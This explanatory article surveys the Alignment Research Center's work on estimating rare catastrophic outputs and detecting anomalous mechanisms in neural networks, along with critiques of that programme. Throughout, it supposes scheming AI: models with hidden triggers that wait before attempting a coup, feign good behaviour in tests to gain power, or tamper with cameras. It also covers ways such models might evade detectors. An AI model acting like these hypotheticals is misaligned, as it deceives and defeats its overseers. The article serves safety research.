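A random network with 4 hidden layers of width 256 has 327,680 weights, about 760 times as many as the *AlgZoo* network that finds the second-largest of ten numbers. ARC can estimate the random network's average output far more efficiently than sampling can, but it has no adequate estimate of the smaller network's accuracy, because training gave the smaller network a mechanism that the random network lacks.

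A random MLP has no learned structure, so ARC's result tests only how well the estimator handles what it treats as random. The estimator does this impressively, estimating the combined effect of an enormous number of small interactions between neurons without listing them or assuming the worst case. The long tail of small effects in a trained model would be a harder test, because those effects come from training and need not behave like independent noise.

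ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction, in which random networks are the base case because every network starts out random. The inductive step would be to update the advice after each step of training, which ARC expects to be much harder (see the section on models trained on real data).

Even random weights can produce structure if a network uses them more than once. In an MLP, each layer has its own weights, so a coincidence in one layer would recur in the next only by chance. A recurrent network applies the same weights at every step and can in principle carry out any computation, so interesting structure is much more likely to arise in it by chance. Neyman and colleagues therefore expect random recurrent networks to be much harder than random MLPs. They think solving this case might be major progress towards the whole matching sampling principle.

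## Small language models: estimating outputs too rare to sample

Sampling is hard to beat at estimating a network's average output, but it fails when the output is very rare. Suppose a developer can test a model on only 10,000 random inputs, and none of them causes a catastrophic failure. A model that fails on one input in 100,000 has a 90% chance of passing this test, and a model that fails on one in a trillion is almost certain to pass. Passing therefore does little to help the developer tell the two models apart. Over a billion uses, though, the first model would fail about 10,000 times, while the second would have only a one in 1,000 chance of failing at all.

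ARC hopes that low probability estimation can use structure to make up for the missing samples. In the earlier example, a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each true of one input in a million, so its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. With 100 million runs for each condition, we could typically estimate each probability to within 10% and their product to within about 17%. Seeing the catastrophe once would take about three billion times as many runs as all three estimates combined.

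The saving requires the conditions to be independent. If the third holds whenever the first two do, the probability is 10⁻¹², a million times higher than if all three were independent. If all three always hold together, it is 10⁻⁶.

### Catastrophe detectors

Estimating the probability of a catastrophe requires a precise definition of one. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposes defining a catastrophe as whatever the catastrophe detector flags. Neyman and colleagues suggest building the detector from several copies of a language model such as GPT-5, which would investigate each output together. Language models can also be used to define milder events. In ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, "the model writes buggy code" could mean that GPT-4 classifies the code as buggy.

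In *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) assumes that a detector has a reasonable chance of catching any catastrophe, and that a useful model could almost entirely avoid triggering it. ARC says it does not yet know how to build such a detector. It also assumes that running the detector on every output after release is impractical, since otherwise developers could block whatever it flagged.

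Even a detector that nearly always misses could be useful. A model might tamper with security cameras so well that the detector catches it only once in a trillion attempts. Sampling would never find that one attempt, but a good estimator could show that the probability of detected tampering is above zero, and developers could then train the model to lower it.

The estimate would not have to be exact either. ARC argues that catastrophic actions are too complicated for a model to take by accident, so a model that sometimes chooses them should have a much higher rate than a harmless one. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that keeps checking whether the year is 2032 and behaves well until it is. Testers could show it newspaper articles with false dates, but a capable model would probably notice inconsistencies. With a good estimator, they could fill in the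 names and events at random instead of having to write a convincing article. A tiny share of the possible articles would convince the model, and the testers could estimate how often it would misbehave.

### The first test on transformers

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried this on three small transformers with one, two and four layers. As a stand-in for a catastrophe, they used the event that the model's top choice for the next token (a word or piece of a word) is one particular token, such as "tree".

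They used eight input distributions in which each token is independent of the others. One produces strings of hexadecimal digits, and another produces English words in random order. A third begins with "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" and continues with random capital letters and punctuation. For each distribution, they picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They found the true probabilities by running the models about 4.3 billion times, but limited each estimation method to the compute needed for about 65,000 runs. With that much compute, ordinary sampling has a 6% chance of producing a one-in-a-million token at least once.

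#### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, in which the rare output is more common, and then corrects for the change. Suppose a model outputs "tree" only when one particular word comes last, which happens in one input in a million. We could generate inputs in which that word comes last half the time. This makes those inputs 500,000 times too common, so we count each "tree" as 1/500,000 of an occurrence. Half of the samples produce "tree", which gives the correct average of one in a million. A few hundred samples are enough to get within about 5% of the true probability.

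In practice, nobody knows in advance which inputs to favour. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) uses gradients to calculate how much each token x at each position i tends to raise the target's output score. It then changes the token's probability from pᵢ(x) to

qᵢ(x) ∝ pᵢ(x) × exp(sᵢ(x)/T),

where sᵢ(x) is the average effect and T controls the size of the change. If T is too small, the method concentrates on a few unrepresentative inputs, and if it is too large, the target stays rare. ITGIS still chooses each position independently. If a model outputs "tree" only when the last two tokens are the same, it cannot favour matching pairs as such.

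Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) scores whole inputs. It takes a random walk through possible inputs, replacing one token at a time and using gradients to propose replacements likely to raise the target's score. Wu and Hilton adapted the method for proposing replacements from one for finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training.

#### Activation extrapolation

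The other two methods run the model on ordinary random inputs, without searching for ones that produce the target. They fit a probability distribution to the results and calculate how often that distribution would produce the target.

Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) measures how far the target's score falls below the highest score and assumes that this shortfall is normally distributed. For example, if the average shortfall is 20 and the standard deviation is 4, the target has the highest score only if the shortfall is at least five standard deviations below its average, which has a probability of about one in 3.5 million.

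Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) is closer to a heuristic explanation, because it relies on the presumption of independence. It splits each sample's activations, taken just before the output scores, into two parts. One part lies along a single direction, chosen because a relatively small shift that way makes the model output the target, and the other part is everything else. The split makes the two parts uncorrelated across the samples. QLD then treats them as independent, so it can combine the first part of any sample with the second part of any other. About 65,000 samples give 4.3 billion combinations, which is also the number of runs Wu and Hilton used to find the true probabilities. The estimate is the share of combinations that would produce the target. Sorting the first parts lets the program count these combinations without checking every one.

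#### Which method won

Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with the Itakura–Saito loss. If r is the true probability divided by the estimate, the loss is r − ln r − 1. An exact estimate has a loss of 0, one that is ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and one that is ten times too low has a loss of 6.7. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss. The methods often returned zero, so they first converted every estimate x to axᶜ + b, with a, b and c fitted to the known answers.

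Both importance sampling methods, ITGIS and MHIS, beat QLD, and QLD beat GLD. GLD was barely better than giving every token the same well-chosen estimate, which is what ordinary sampling amounts to after the conversion. ITGIS did better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones. The Alignment Research Center attributes this to larger models depending more on interactions between tokens. The methods' performance varied a lot between input distributions.

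This was a setback for ARC, though QLD is a weak example of the methods ARC hopes for. It models only the last layer's activations and does not explain how the earlier layers produce them. It also fits its distribution to samples, so it is not fully mechanistic in ARC's later sense. Hilton said that the methods ARC hopes for would make much more use of the intermediate layers.

ARC also has a theoretical reason to seek alternatives to importance sampling, which has to find inputs that produce the rare output. Finding them is impractical when the output depends on a cryptographic hash, as in the earlier example, but treating the hash as random still gives an estimate of the output's probability.

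### Scoring without the answers

Two years later, Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, objected that Wu and Hilton's conversion uses the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. When they scored the methods without the conversion, on the same models and distributions, the ranking changed. Both importance sampling methods often estimate zero for the rarest tokens. QLD avoids zeros but tends to overestimate, especially for those tokens. They attribute the overestimation to the two parts being uncorrelated but not independent.

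Parulekar and Liu designed a loss that stays finite when the estimate is zero. They also introduced a method that draws simulated activations from a fitted distribution, keeps those closest to producing the target, generates more like them and repeats. If it keeps a tenth of the activations in each of six rounds, for example, the estimated probability is one in a million.

When the loss penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method beat all the older ones on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When the loss penalized underestimates much more heavily, QLD did better than the new method because QLD erred toward overestimates. Importance sampling's earlier lead therefore seems to have depended partly on a conversion that a developer could not make.

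The comparison is least reliable for the rarest tokens. A one-in-a-billion token appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its "true" probability is uncertain by about 48%. Methods that work with activations may also generate extreme activations that no possible text would produce, a problem importance sampling doesn't have.

### Larger models

Developers could easily block a single dangerous token with a filter, so they worry more about harmful behaviour that takes a long response or many steps. Researchers have started to estimate how often larger models produce harmful or wasteful responses.

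Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed question when its answers are sampled at random. They make an unsafe version of the model by shifting its activations, sample answers from this version, and weight each answer by how likely the original model would be to give it. This lets them estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. With 500 samples from the original model, the chance of seeing even one such answer is about 5%.

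Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) present RareTrap in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. The method needs only a model's answers, so it also works on commercial models. They tested ten open-weight models for extremely long or repetitive answers, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 for extremely long ones only. RareTrap turns random numbers into strings of tokens and uses these as prompts. It then keeps the prompts that gave the most extreme answers, varies them and repeats the process, much like Parulekar and Liu's method. It can produce an estimate from as few as 200 runs. However, the prompts are not samples of what people ask, so Eshra and colleagues recommend using the estimated probabilities to compare models, not to predict how often users will see the behaviour.

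Both methods use sampling, so they must produce the rare behaviour before they can estimate its probability. RareTrap can work towards very long answers through moderately long ones. But a model with a secret trigger might behave perfectly on every input that lacks the trigger, which would leave such a search with no intermediate behaviour to follow.

### Rare outputs of random networks

An estimator that works from the weights can estimate the probability of a rare output without having to sample it, and ARC has one that performs very well on random networks. Wilson Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU in their random networks with a threshold function that outputs 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability that this input is above 3, so cumulant propagation, which carries summary statistics from layer to layer, can estimate it like any other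 average.

The experiment tested 205 networks of width 256 with four hidden layers. The mechanistic estimate, which tracked cumulants up to the third order, took about as much compute as running a network 5,695 times. With that many runs, sampling is less accurate than always guessing zero for probabilities below about one in 5,695. At probabilities 100 times lower, around one in 570,000, sampling has a typical error of ten times the true probability, while the mechanistic estimate had an error of less than 30%. Sampling would need more than six million runs to match that, over 1,000 times as much compute. The mechanistic estimate was more accurate than every baseline until the probability fell to about one in 57 million, nearly 10,000 times lower than one in 5,695.

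In a trained language model, however, the estimator could miss the structure that makes a rare output possible. It ignores most relationships among more than three activations. These have little effect in a wide random network, but training can make them important. For example, a hidden trigger might require ten neurons to be active at once, with no sign of this in any group of three. Neyman and colleagues do not expect cumulant propagation to work even for a network with one hidden layer if its output weights are trained, because the largest cumulants may then be high-order.

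Wu and colleagues suggest separating trained weights into a structured part, which training selected, and a random part. They think finding the structured part will probably require a record of the training. Real text is another difficulty because developers know it only through examples, whereas a formula completely describes the random networks' inputs. In October 2025 Hilton acknowledged that ARC had not demonstrated its approach on realistic transformers.

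### Objections to the goal itself

David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, doubts that better methods would be enough. In *Low Probability Estimation* (2025), Matolcsi describes a model that misbehaves only when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. Suppose each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts. Under the presumption of independence, the probability of all three occurring together is (2/10,000)³, or eight in a trillion. But people who write unkind prompts may also be more likely to write untrue ones. If the three properties always occurred together, the probability would be two in 10,000, 25 million times higher.

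This correlation comes from the people who write the prompts, so it need not appear anywhere in the model. As Matolcsi reports it, ARC's reply is that nobody can hope to do better. If the model has learned the correlation, its weights contain it and a good explanation should find it. If not, the estimator does not need to know more than the model does. Matolcsi accepts this as reasonable, but thinks it leaves little everyday use for the estimates, because a model usually has no information about how often users will provoke it into some odd misbehaviour. (The next section takes up the wider problem of empirical regularities.)

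#### A trigger that nobody can produce

Christiano has long used the example of a model that behaves well until it eventually receives the prime factors of RSA-2048, and then attempts a coup. RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number, the product of two large primes. Anyone who has the factors can check them by multiplying, but finding them would take far more computing power than anyone is known to have.

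If testers put random numbers of the right length into their prompts, the chance that one of them is a correct factor is less than one in 10³⁰⁰. Even a perfect estimator would give a catastrophe probability about that small. Training the model to lower that probability would probably have no effect, because any error in the estimate would be far larger.

ARC's answer is to use distributions that people can define but not sample from. Hilton's example is the set of all inputs whose hash begins with a long string of zeros. For RSA-2048, the distribution could be prompts that contain two whole numbers above 1 whose product is RSA-2048. Every such prompt contains the trigger. Nobody can write one down, but an estimator that works from the definition would not need an example. A person or search program would still have to find this condition, perhaps by identifying the multiplication check in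 the model's weights. Hilton offered the idea only as a possibility, and Matolcsi knew of no proposed solution.

#### Text with countless routes to one ending

Matolcsi's greatest doubt is about open-ended text. One example is the probability that ChatGPT, prompted with ten random words from a dictionary, writes at least 100 words and ends with "I want to kill you". A story could reach that ending in countless ways, each very unlikely, and Matolcsi sees no way to estimate their total probability. If ChatGPT can search the web while it writes, the probability also depends on what it finds.

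ARC again replies that an estimator only has to know the probability as well as the model does. Matolcsi spent a year at ARC trying to understand what this means and still could not explain it. The model's knowledge could be a number that a scheming model has worked out for itself, such as the chance that its trigger will ever appear. But that number would be a belief the model holds while planning, and finding it is the older problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which means finding out what a model knows when it may not answer honestly. Matolcsi does not see how following probability distributions through the network would help with that.

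ARC's argument about deliberate catastrophes is a stronger reply. ARC mainly wants to detect a model that would deliberately do harm under some condition, whereas a story that drifts into a threat is an accident. For that purpose, an estimator only has to detect that the condition exists. This is a much easier goal, but it means giving up accurate failure rates, which a developer would need to show that a model is safe enough to release.

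### Training a model to lower the estimate

An inaccurate estimate could still be useful if developers train the model to lower it. In ARC's scheme, one program searches for input distributions on which the estimated probability of catastrophe is high, and training changes the model to reduce the estimate on those distributions. Ordinary adversarial training does the same with individual inputs. If the estimate comes from importance sampling, ARC's scheme is nearly the same as adversarial training, because importance sampling has to find inputs that trigger the bad behaviour. Training against an estimate based on activations or weights could also reduce dangers that nobody has managed to trigger. Matolcsi finds this use promising and thinks experiments with much simpler tools than ARC's could be worthwhile.

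The main risk is that training lowers the estimate without lowering the true probability of a catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe requires two independent conditions, each true of one input in 1,000. An estimator that assumes independence gives the correct probability, one in a million. Training might then reduce each condition to one input in 2,000 but make them always occur together. The estimate would fall to one in four million, while the true probability would rise to one in 2,000. A better estimator might account for this correlation, but training would still favour any correlation it did not account for.

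Matolcsi also expects suitable distributions to be very hard to construct. Every input has to look realistic, and the search has to identify, without a single example, a kind of situation in which the model might misbehave. Hilton suggests filling in uncertain details at random, which would help with realism, but somebody still has to guess which details matter.

The model could also learn to produce catastrophic outputs that the catastrophe detector misses. Neyman and colleagues propose adding a second detector, based on mechanistic anomaly detection, that flags any output that passes the first one for an unusual reason. Training would then count an output as bad if either detector flagged it. Nobody has built this second detector for a large model. In ARC's test of training on a mechanistic estimate, one small network learned to imitate another, and the test did not involve rare events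 or a detector.

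## Models trained on real data: memorised facts and the long tail

If you give GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, the word "Barack", it will probably continue with "Obama". David Matolcsi uses this example to show a limit on what we can explain by studying a network. The full explanation includes the 2008 US election and everything that led up to it, and none of that is in the weights. We can learn at most from the weights that GPT-2 has stored the connection, and how it retrieves it.

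A fact like this is an empirical regularity, meaning that a model learned it from data and its cause lies in the world. The small networks that rank numbers contain no such facts. Their tasks are defined exactly and their inputs come from a formula, so mathematics can in principle explain all of their behaviour. ARC chose those tasks partly to postpone the problem of empirical regularities. Matolcsi noticed that ARC's discussions of other hard questions often ended with a promise to return to them after solving this problem, and came to suspect that the project would fail at it.

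The category could grow too large. If a model always behaves well when testers ask it to, someone could call this another regularity from the training data that needs no further explanation. But a model that means well and a model that is waiting for a chance to seize power could have the same test record. ARC needs a principle that lets it accept "Barack Obama" as a plain fact without accepting the model's good behaviour as one.

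A reader of Matolcsi's post suggested avoiding the problem by making everything formal. One network would generate realistic inputs from random numbers and another would detect catastrophes, so the probability of a catastrophe would be a purely mathematical quantity. Another participant replied that this only moves the problem to the generator, which has to learn from real text to produce realistic inputs. An ARC researcher who had hoped to leave the issue for later conceded in the same discussion that no realistic use of the method could avoid it.

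### Deciding what to explain

ARC's plan in 2025, as Matolcsi describes it, avoided drawing a sharp line. A program would build an explanation piece by piece, with a budget set at some percentage of the compute used to train the model. A loss function would score the explanation by how much of the important behaviour it covered, so the program would start with whatever was most important and easiest to explain. By the time the budget ran out, the program would ideally have explained every part of the behaviour that could hide deception. Matolcsi uses the term "capacity allocation" for the problem of directing this budget.

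The loss function would have to give the program no credit for explaining why "Obama" follows "Barack". It would also have to reward breaking "the model behaves well in tests" into smaller claims, such as "the model wants power" and "behaving well in tests will help it get power", if that is how the model works. Nobody knows how to write such a function. In the earlier example of falling apples and the orbiting Moon, the program wastes its budget on a theory of gravity that the model never learned.

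We might avoid such waste by explaining only the model's reasoning and ignoring what it knows about the world. Matolcsi doubts that the two can be separated, and thinks the knowledge sometimes matters. For example, to estimate how often a model will see its signal to start a coup, we may need to know what inputs it expects after release. The model's reasoning could also, like human psychology, be full of habits whose causes the model doesn't know, and a program could spend as long on those as on gravity.

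ARC also considered working backwards from a catastrophe detector. The idea was to treat the model and the detector as a single network, explain why it rarely reports a catastrophe, and trace that explanation back to the parts of the model that matter for it. Most trivia would then not need explaining. But Matolcsi says ARC had no concrete plan for tracing anything back through the detector.

One commenter on the post argued that ordinary training already solves a similar problem. A language model has too few weights to memorise separately that apples fall, pears fall and so on. Gradient descent still stores "Barack Obama" as a single fact, but it compresses the facts about falling fruit into something more general, and nobody has to specify which facts to compress. A well-designed loss for explanations might treat a fact as an axiom only if training did. Deliberate deception would not be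 an axiom, because the model arrives at it by reasoning.

Matolcsi was not persuaded. Training finds general rules because they improve the model's predictions. Explaining that a model is scheming doesn't improve the model's predictions, and the explanation may not be simpler than the alternative. Some other criterion would have to lead the program to that explanation, and it would have to exclude all the other facts that don't affect performance.

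### Tools, people and goals

The problem gets worse when a model uses tools. Its success at a task might depend on a Python interpreter working correctly, on what a search engine returns or on how people answer its questions. ARC again held that an explanation only has to contain as much information about the world as the model does. Matolcsi never understood how this fits with ARC's aim of explaining why the model actually succeeds, rather than why its success would be expected from the information it contains.

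We usually explain people's behaviour by their goals. For example, we expect to find food in a shop because the staff are competent and stocking the shelves is their job, even if we don't know where the food comes from. Matolcsi calls this a teleological explanation, and thinks there is no other concise way to explain events in a world full of people and AI systems.

But such an explanation can hide what ARC wants to find. Suppose an AI system guards a diamond, and we explain why the diamond appears on camera by saying that the system is competent and its goal is to keep the diamond on camera. The same explanation is true of a system that steals the diamond and tampers with the cameras. Matolcsi knew of no rule for how much of an explanation may depend on goals.

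The same difficulty arises if the system hires people or builds another AI to do the work. An ARC researcher replied in 2026 that the first AI would then be as unsure as we are whether the second is aligned. The first AI could use ARC's methods, but they would not guarantee that every later system is safe.

### Searching for explanations during training

Even if we can score explanations well, we still have to find them. In 2022 Christiano argued in ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* that if explanations are no larger than models, finding an explanation might take no longer than finding the model. For example, if we could explain why GPT-3 associates "happy" with "smile" in at most 175 billion parameters, the number GPT-3 has, a blind search for the explanation would take no longer than a blind search for the model.

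Training improves the model in small steps rather than by blind search, so the argument has to apply at each step. If we have a good explanation of the current model and a training step changes the model slightly, we should be able to update the explanation with a change that is no larger. Christiano thought that if this worked for a simple search that tries random changes, it would plausibly work for gradient descent too.

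Christiano also gave a counterexample to the idea that explanations are no larger than models. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that live or die according to the state of their neighbours. Its rules fit into about 200 bits, but explaining some regularity in the grid's behaviour might require describing a particular arrangement of 250 cells, which a search limited to 200 bits could not find.

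However, an arrangement can noticeably affect random grids only if it appears in them fairly often. A program that examines random cells, using as much compute as the simulation, should find the arrangement about as quickly as the simulation does. Christiano therefore revised the claim to say that finding an explanation should take no more compute than finding the model and running it. ARC had neither a proof of this nor a clear counterexample.

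One could object that ARC has only moved all the difficulty of alignment into the phrase "find an explanation". Christiano replied that a formal definition of an explanation would at least turn a vague philosophical problem into a search with a measurable target, but ARC still lacks that definition.

The search for an explanation also has to begin early, because the structure in finished weights could be as hard to find as that of an obfuscated program. Language models are first pre-trained to predict the next token in a huge amount of text, and at that stage there is no particular task or failure to explain. The explanation would have to cover why the model predicts text well, and be general enough for developers to adapt it later to any behaviour they worry about. Matolcsi finds this daunting but theoretically possible, since the model's own abilities are general enough to adapt in the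 same way.

A company might also keep building on an old base model whose training nobody recorded. As Matolcsi understood it, ARC thought this could be fatal to its plans, and that ARC might have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch.

### ARC's revised answer

In 2025 ARC still expected to treat some logical facts as empirical regularities, such as a queen being worth nine pawns in chess. The researcher who returned in 2026 called this scary. It is hard to insist on an explanation for a model's honesty after accepting the queen's value without one.

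ARC now wants to explain everything that follows from computation and take only facts about the data as given. Two chess programs playing each other are a purely computational system, so ARC has to explain the value of a queen. An estimator should be able to work out from the programs that losing a queen makes one of them, say, 96.2% less likely to win, and its estimate should be more accurate than one from playing out games with the same compute. ARC could not attribute a failure here to empirical regularities.

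ARC would use ordinary machine learning to find facts about the data, judging each description by how well it predicts. It would prefer the simplest facts from which the model's behaviour follows. "Obama follows Barack" is simple and takes up a tiny share of a model's weights. "This model always behaves well when asked" could be a fact about the data only if somebody had run the model on every candidate input and removed those on which it misbehaved. Describing that filter would require describing the whole model, so a method that favours simple facts would not choose it.

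This is better than a list of permitted exceptions, but some capacity allocation remains because ARC still has to decide which facts about the data to learn. The researcher proposed learning whatever is needed to predict the model's loss. The model acquired its knowledge by reducing that loss, so this should cover everything it could have learned. ARC has not tested the idea and does not plan to until it can explain networks in purely computational settings.

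Mike Winer of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) argues that ARC's rule against assuming that unseen cases resemble seen ones applies to models, so sampling data to learn about it does not break the rule. Analysing a model's weights could not reveal how often people ask for homework help or relationship advice, so we have to measure that. Training optimises a model to look good to us, but nobody has optimised the world that way, except where an attacker has poisoned the data.

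Separating the two can also make an estimate more accurate. In Winer's simplest case, the inputs follow a normal distribution with a known variance and an unknown average. Suppose the variance is 1, the true average is 0, and the network outputs 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise. Its average output is then about 0.00135. If we estimate this by averaging the network's outputs on 1,000 samples, the typical error is 0.0012, almost as large as the answer. If we instead use the samples to estimate the average input, and calculate the chance of an input above 3 from that, the typical error is 0.00014, about 10% of the answer.

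The improvement depends on an accurate description of the data. If the true standard deviation were 1.1 instead of 1, the network would output 1 at more than twice the rate we calculated. Nobody has a comparable formula for the text people type into a chatbot. Winer suggests using a generative model to describe such data, but says ARC has spent very little time on the problem.

### Where the long tail goes

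The single explanation that the returning researcher described, roughly as large as the model, is also relevant to the long tail. ARC now imagines a family of estimators, G_m(X | π), where X is the quantity to estimate, π is the explanation and m is the compute budget. If X comes from a random network, π can be empty. If a very specific question about a trained network takes n bits to state, answering it might take another n bits of explanation on top of π.

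π does not include unstructured details, and the estimator works out more of them as m increases. Christiano likewise writes in the discussion under *Returning to ARC* that ARC wants to capture all the structure a model has learned, but that the model's behaviour contains an exponential amount of unstructured detail.

By this distinction, much of the long tail belongs in the explanation, because a model's memorised facts, exceptions and small rules of thumb result from training. ARC can include them because nobody has to read the explanation, but having to find them all is a large part of why the plan is so ambitious.

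The rest of the tail consists of accidental interactions between parts of the network, and accounting for them takes compute. Under the matching sampling principle, the only guarantee is that this takes no more compute than sampling, which needs four times as much compute to halve the typical error. That is good enough for estimating average behaviour. It would not be enough if unstructured detail alone could cause a rare catastrophe, but ARC expects deliberate catastrophes to require learned structure.

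Small effects can also be partly structured. In the earlier example, 10,000 contributions of +0.01 or −0.01 typically add up to a total of about 1 in size if their signs are random. If training has made 51% of them positive, the total is 2, although no single contribution looks unusual. An estimator that treated the signs as random would not account for this, but an explanation would need only one extra number, the 51%, to correct it.

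ARC's approach could avoid listing the long tail wherever a few numbers summarise the combined effect of many small parts. But if 10,000 small effects each have their own unrelated cause, the explanation has to list them one by one. No experiment has shown which case is more common in a language model.

### First steps with trained weights

The first trained network that ARC seriously tried to analyse has a single, very wide hidden layer. The weights into that layer are random and fixed, and gradient descent trains only the weights out of it. Neyman and colleagues want to estimate the network's average output for normally distributed inputs.

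They look at the sum that enters the final activation function and write it in terms of Hermite polynomials, the same polynomials that cumulant propagation uses. With only one input, x, and no terms above degree 2, the sum would be

f(x) = a + bx + c(x² − 1).

Its cumulants then follow from the coefficients. The average is a, the variance is b² + 2c², and the third-order cumulant is 6b²c + 8c³. An estimator can use enough of these cumulants to work out the average output after the final activation.

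Here the advice is the list of coefficients. With 100 inputs, there are up to 100³, or a million, coefficients of degree 3. A hidden layer of a million neurons has a million trained output weights, so the advice could list coefficients up to about degree 3 without exceeding the allowed length.

ARC also believes that a program can learn the coefficients while the network trains, as the "train and explain" version of the matching sampling principle requires. This is plausible because each coefficient is a sum over the hidden neurons, weighted by their output weights, so it is easy to calculate how every coefficient changes when a training step changes an output weight.

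Computing the cumulants from the coefficients is harder. With many inputs and high degrees, the short formulas above turn into infinite sums. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, there is time to add up enough terms by brute force. Otherwise the estimator must identify which terms are small enough to ignore. In 2025 Neyman and colleagues reported substantial progress on this but no full solution, and warned that the finished algorithm might be slower than sampling in practice.

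The setting is also narrow because training never changes what the hidden neurons respond to. The network can only learn how to combine a fixed set of random features, whereas language models also learn the features themselves, over many layers.

ARC had published no later result on trained networks on its blog by 12 November 2026. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano wrote that explaining the *AlgZoo* networks would be a huge milestone. These include the 432-weight network, which still lacks an adequate estimate. Another commenter reported calculating that network's accuracy exactly from its weights, but has kept the code private.

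### Splitting weights into structure and noise

For deeper networks, ARC has suggested that the advice could describe a distribution from which the trained weights look like a random draw. Suppose a layer has a 256 × 256 grid of 65,536 weights, and training has added to each weight's random starting value the product of one number for its row and one for its column. The estimator could take these 512 row and column numbers as advice and treat everything else in the layer as random.

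Winer connects this idea with sophistication, a concept from the theory of computation. The shortest program that prints a long random string is about as long as the string, which makes the string seem very complex, even though the only important fact about it is that it is random. Sophistication measures only the length of the part that describes the pattern and ignores the random remainder. An explanation of this kind would describe an unusual network as a typical member of an unusual family, which would help because ARC's methods work best on typical networks.

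ARC admits that the idea doesn't work exactly as stated. A network could start by applying a one-way function, which is easy to compute but impractical to reverse, to its own weights. The weights might then look random, with the structure that matters appearing only in the function's output. The advice would have to describe that output instead of the weights.

The remainder may also not be random. Even in the small transformer that finds the largest of four numbers, the remainder that Gross and colleagues compared with random noise contained some structure. Such structure could build up more in a model with many layers.

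### Detecting behaviour that happens for an unusual reason

ARC's original use for explanations was mechanistic anomaly detection, which Christiano described in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). For example, a model predicts what security cameras will show in a vault that holds a diamond. In all the training examples, the diamond stays in place and the cameras show it there. Suppose the explanation is that the cameras pick up light from an object that doesn't move. When the model predicts that the diamond will appear on camera in a new situation, we check whether that explanation still applies.

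A diamond normally looks the same from one frame of video to the next because small disturbances don't move it. If a robber swaps it for a fake between two frames, that explanation no longer works, and the picture stays the same only because the robber made a careful copy. Christiano argued that even an atom-for-atom copy would count as an anomaly, because the swap is a very large disturbance that happens to leave an identical object behind.

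Let f(x) measure some property of the model's output on an input x, and let E[f] be its average over the training set. For a new input x*, the method estimates how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] comes from the causes of ordinary variation in f. The input itself may look normal, because the method examines how the model processes it.

One of ARC's proposed tests uses the Game of Life, where a small pattern called a glider moves diagonally across the grid, one cell every four steps. Two sensors are 50 cells apart along a diagonal. In the training examples, the second sensor detects a live cell exactly 200 steps after the first because the same glider has passed both. In a new example, two different gliders might reach the sensors 200 steps apart by coincidence. The detector should distinguish this case from the training examples even though the sensor readings are identical.

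Backdoors are a more practical test. The detector is given a model and an input that may contain the hidden trigger, and only has to recognise whether the model is responding unusually to that input. ARC expects this to be far easier than finding the trigger in advance, the task that low probability estimation would have to help with.

#### False alarms

Matolcsi mainly objects that a new situation can be unusual without being dangerous. Suppose a robber sends a swarm of tiny robots to steal the diamond, and the AI guard builds its own swarm to shoot them down. The diamond stays in the vault, but through a process that never occurred in training. It is hard to see how a detector could accept this and still flag tampering with the cameras. ARC's researchers agreed that very strange cases would cause false alarms, but Matolcsi expected false alarms even when a robber just brought an unfamiliar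 type of drill.

Defining the usual reason more broadly would reduce the false alarms but might miss real attacks. A scheming model behaves well in training because that helps it gain power, and in a sense it later attacks for the same reason. Christiano hoped that the mechanisms would still differ. In training, the model's answers vary with its beliefs about the world while its decision to be honest stays fixed, and in an attack that decision changes.

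ARC's proposed way to distinguish harmless surprises from tampering relies on tampering being fragile. An honest guard who takes only half of the planned actions may let the diamond be stolen, but all the cameras will show that it is gone. A tamperer who does the same may leave one camera showing a diamond and another showing an empty vault. If a model predicts that carrying out only part of its plan would produce such a contradiction, the plan probably involves tampering.

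Matolcsi likes the idea but points out that an honest guard could fail this test. If the robber is also trying to tamper with the cameras, removing half of the guard's actions leaves some cameras unprotected, and they will contradict the others. ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution. Matolcsi also couldn't see why the test needs heuristic explanations, since you could delete parts of a plan and see what the model predicts.

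ARC has tried to make the problem more precise by assuming a trusted model that is too slow for everyday use. A faster, untrusted model learns to give the same answers, and an anomaly is any case where the two would disagree. The detector must find these cases without running the slow model. Matolcsi thinks this could be hopeless too. A slow chess program might search every possible continuation, while a fast neural network recognises good positions. They would often choose the same move, but the steps of one need not correspond to anything in the other.

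In June 2026 Winer wrote that nobody had turned mechanistic anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for it. Winer had no idea how it would work, and had the impression that nobody else at ARC did either. Many colleagues remain optimistic, but ARC has mostly set the work aside while it tries to explain why models achieve low loss.

### The odds each side gives

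When Matolcsi published these objections in 2025, ARC recommended them to readers who wanted to understand the obstacles to its plans. Matolcsi put the chance that the full plan would work at about 0%, admitting that this might sound overconfident, and reported that ARC's researchers usually said 10–20%. With so much at stake, even a small chance would have been a reason for Matolcsi to stay at ARC.

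Christiano's 2026 estimate of about 10% is for a similarly demanding set of goals. The goals include finding explanations automatically and applying them to models trained on real data by separating what a model has learned about the world from how it computes. He also thinks that if ARC is going to fail, there is a significant chance it will find out within 6 to 12 months.

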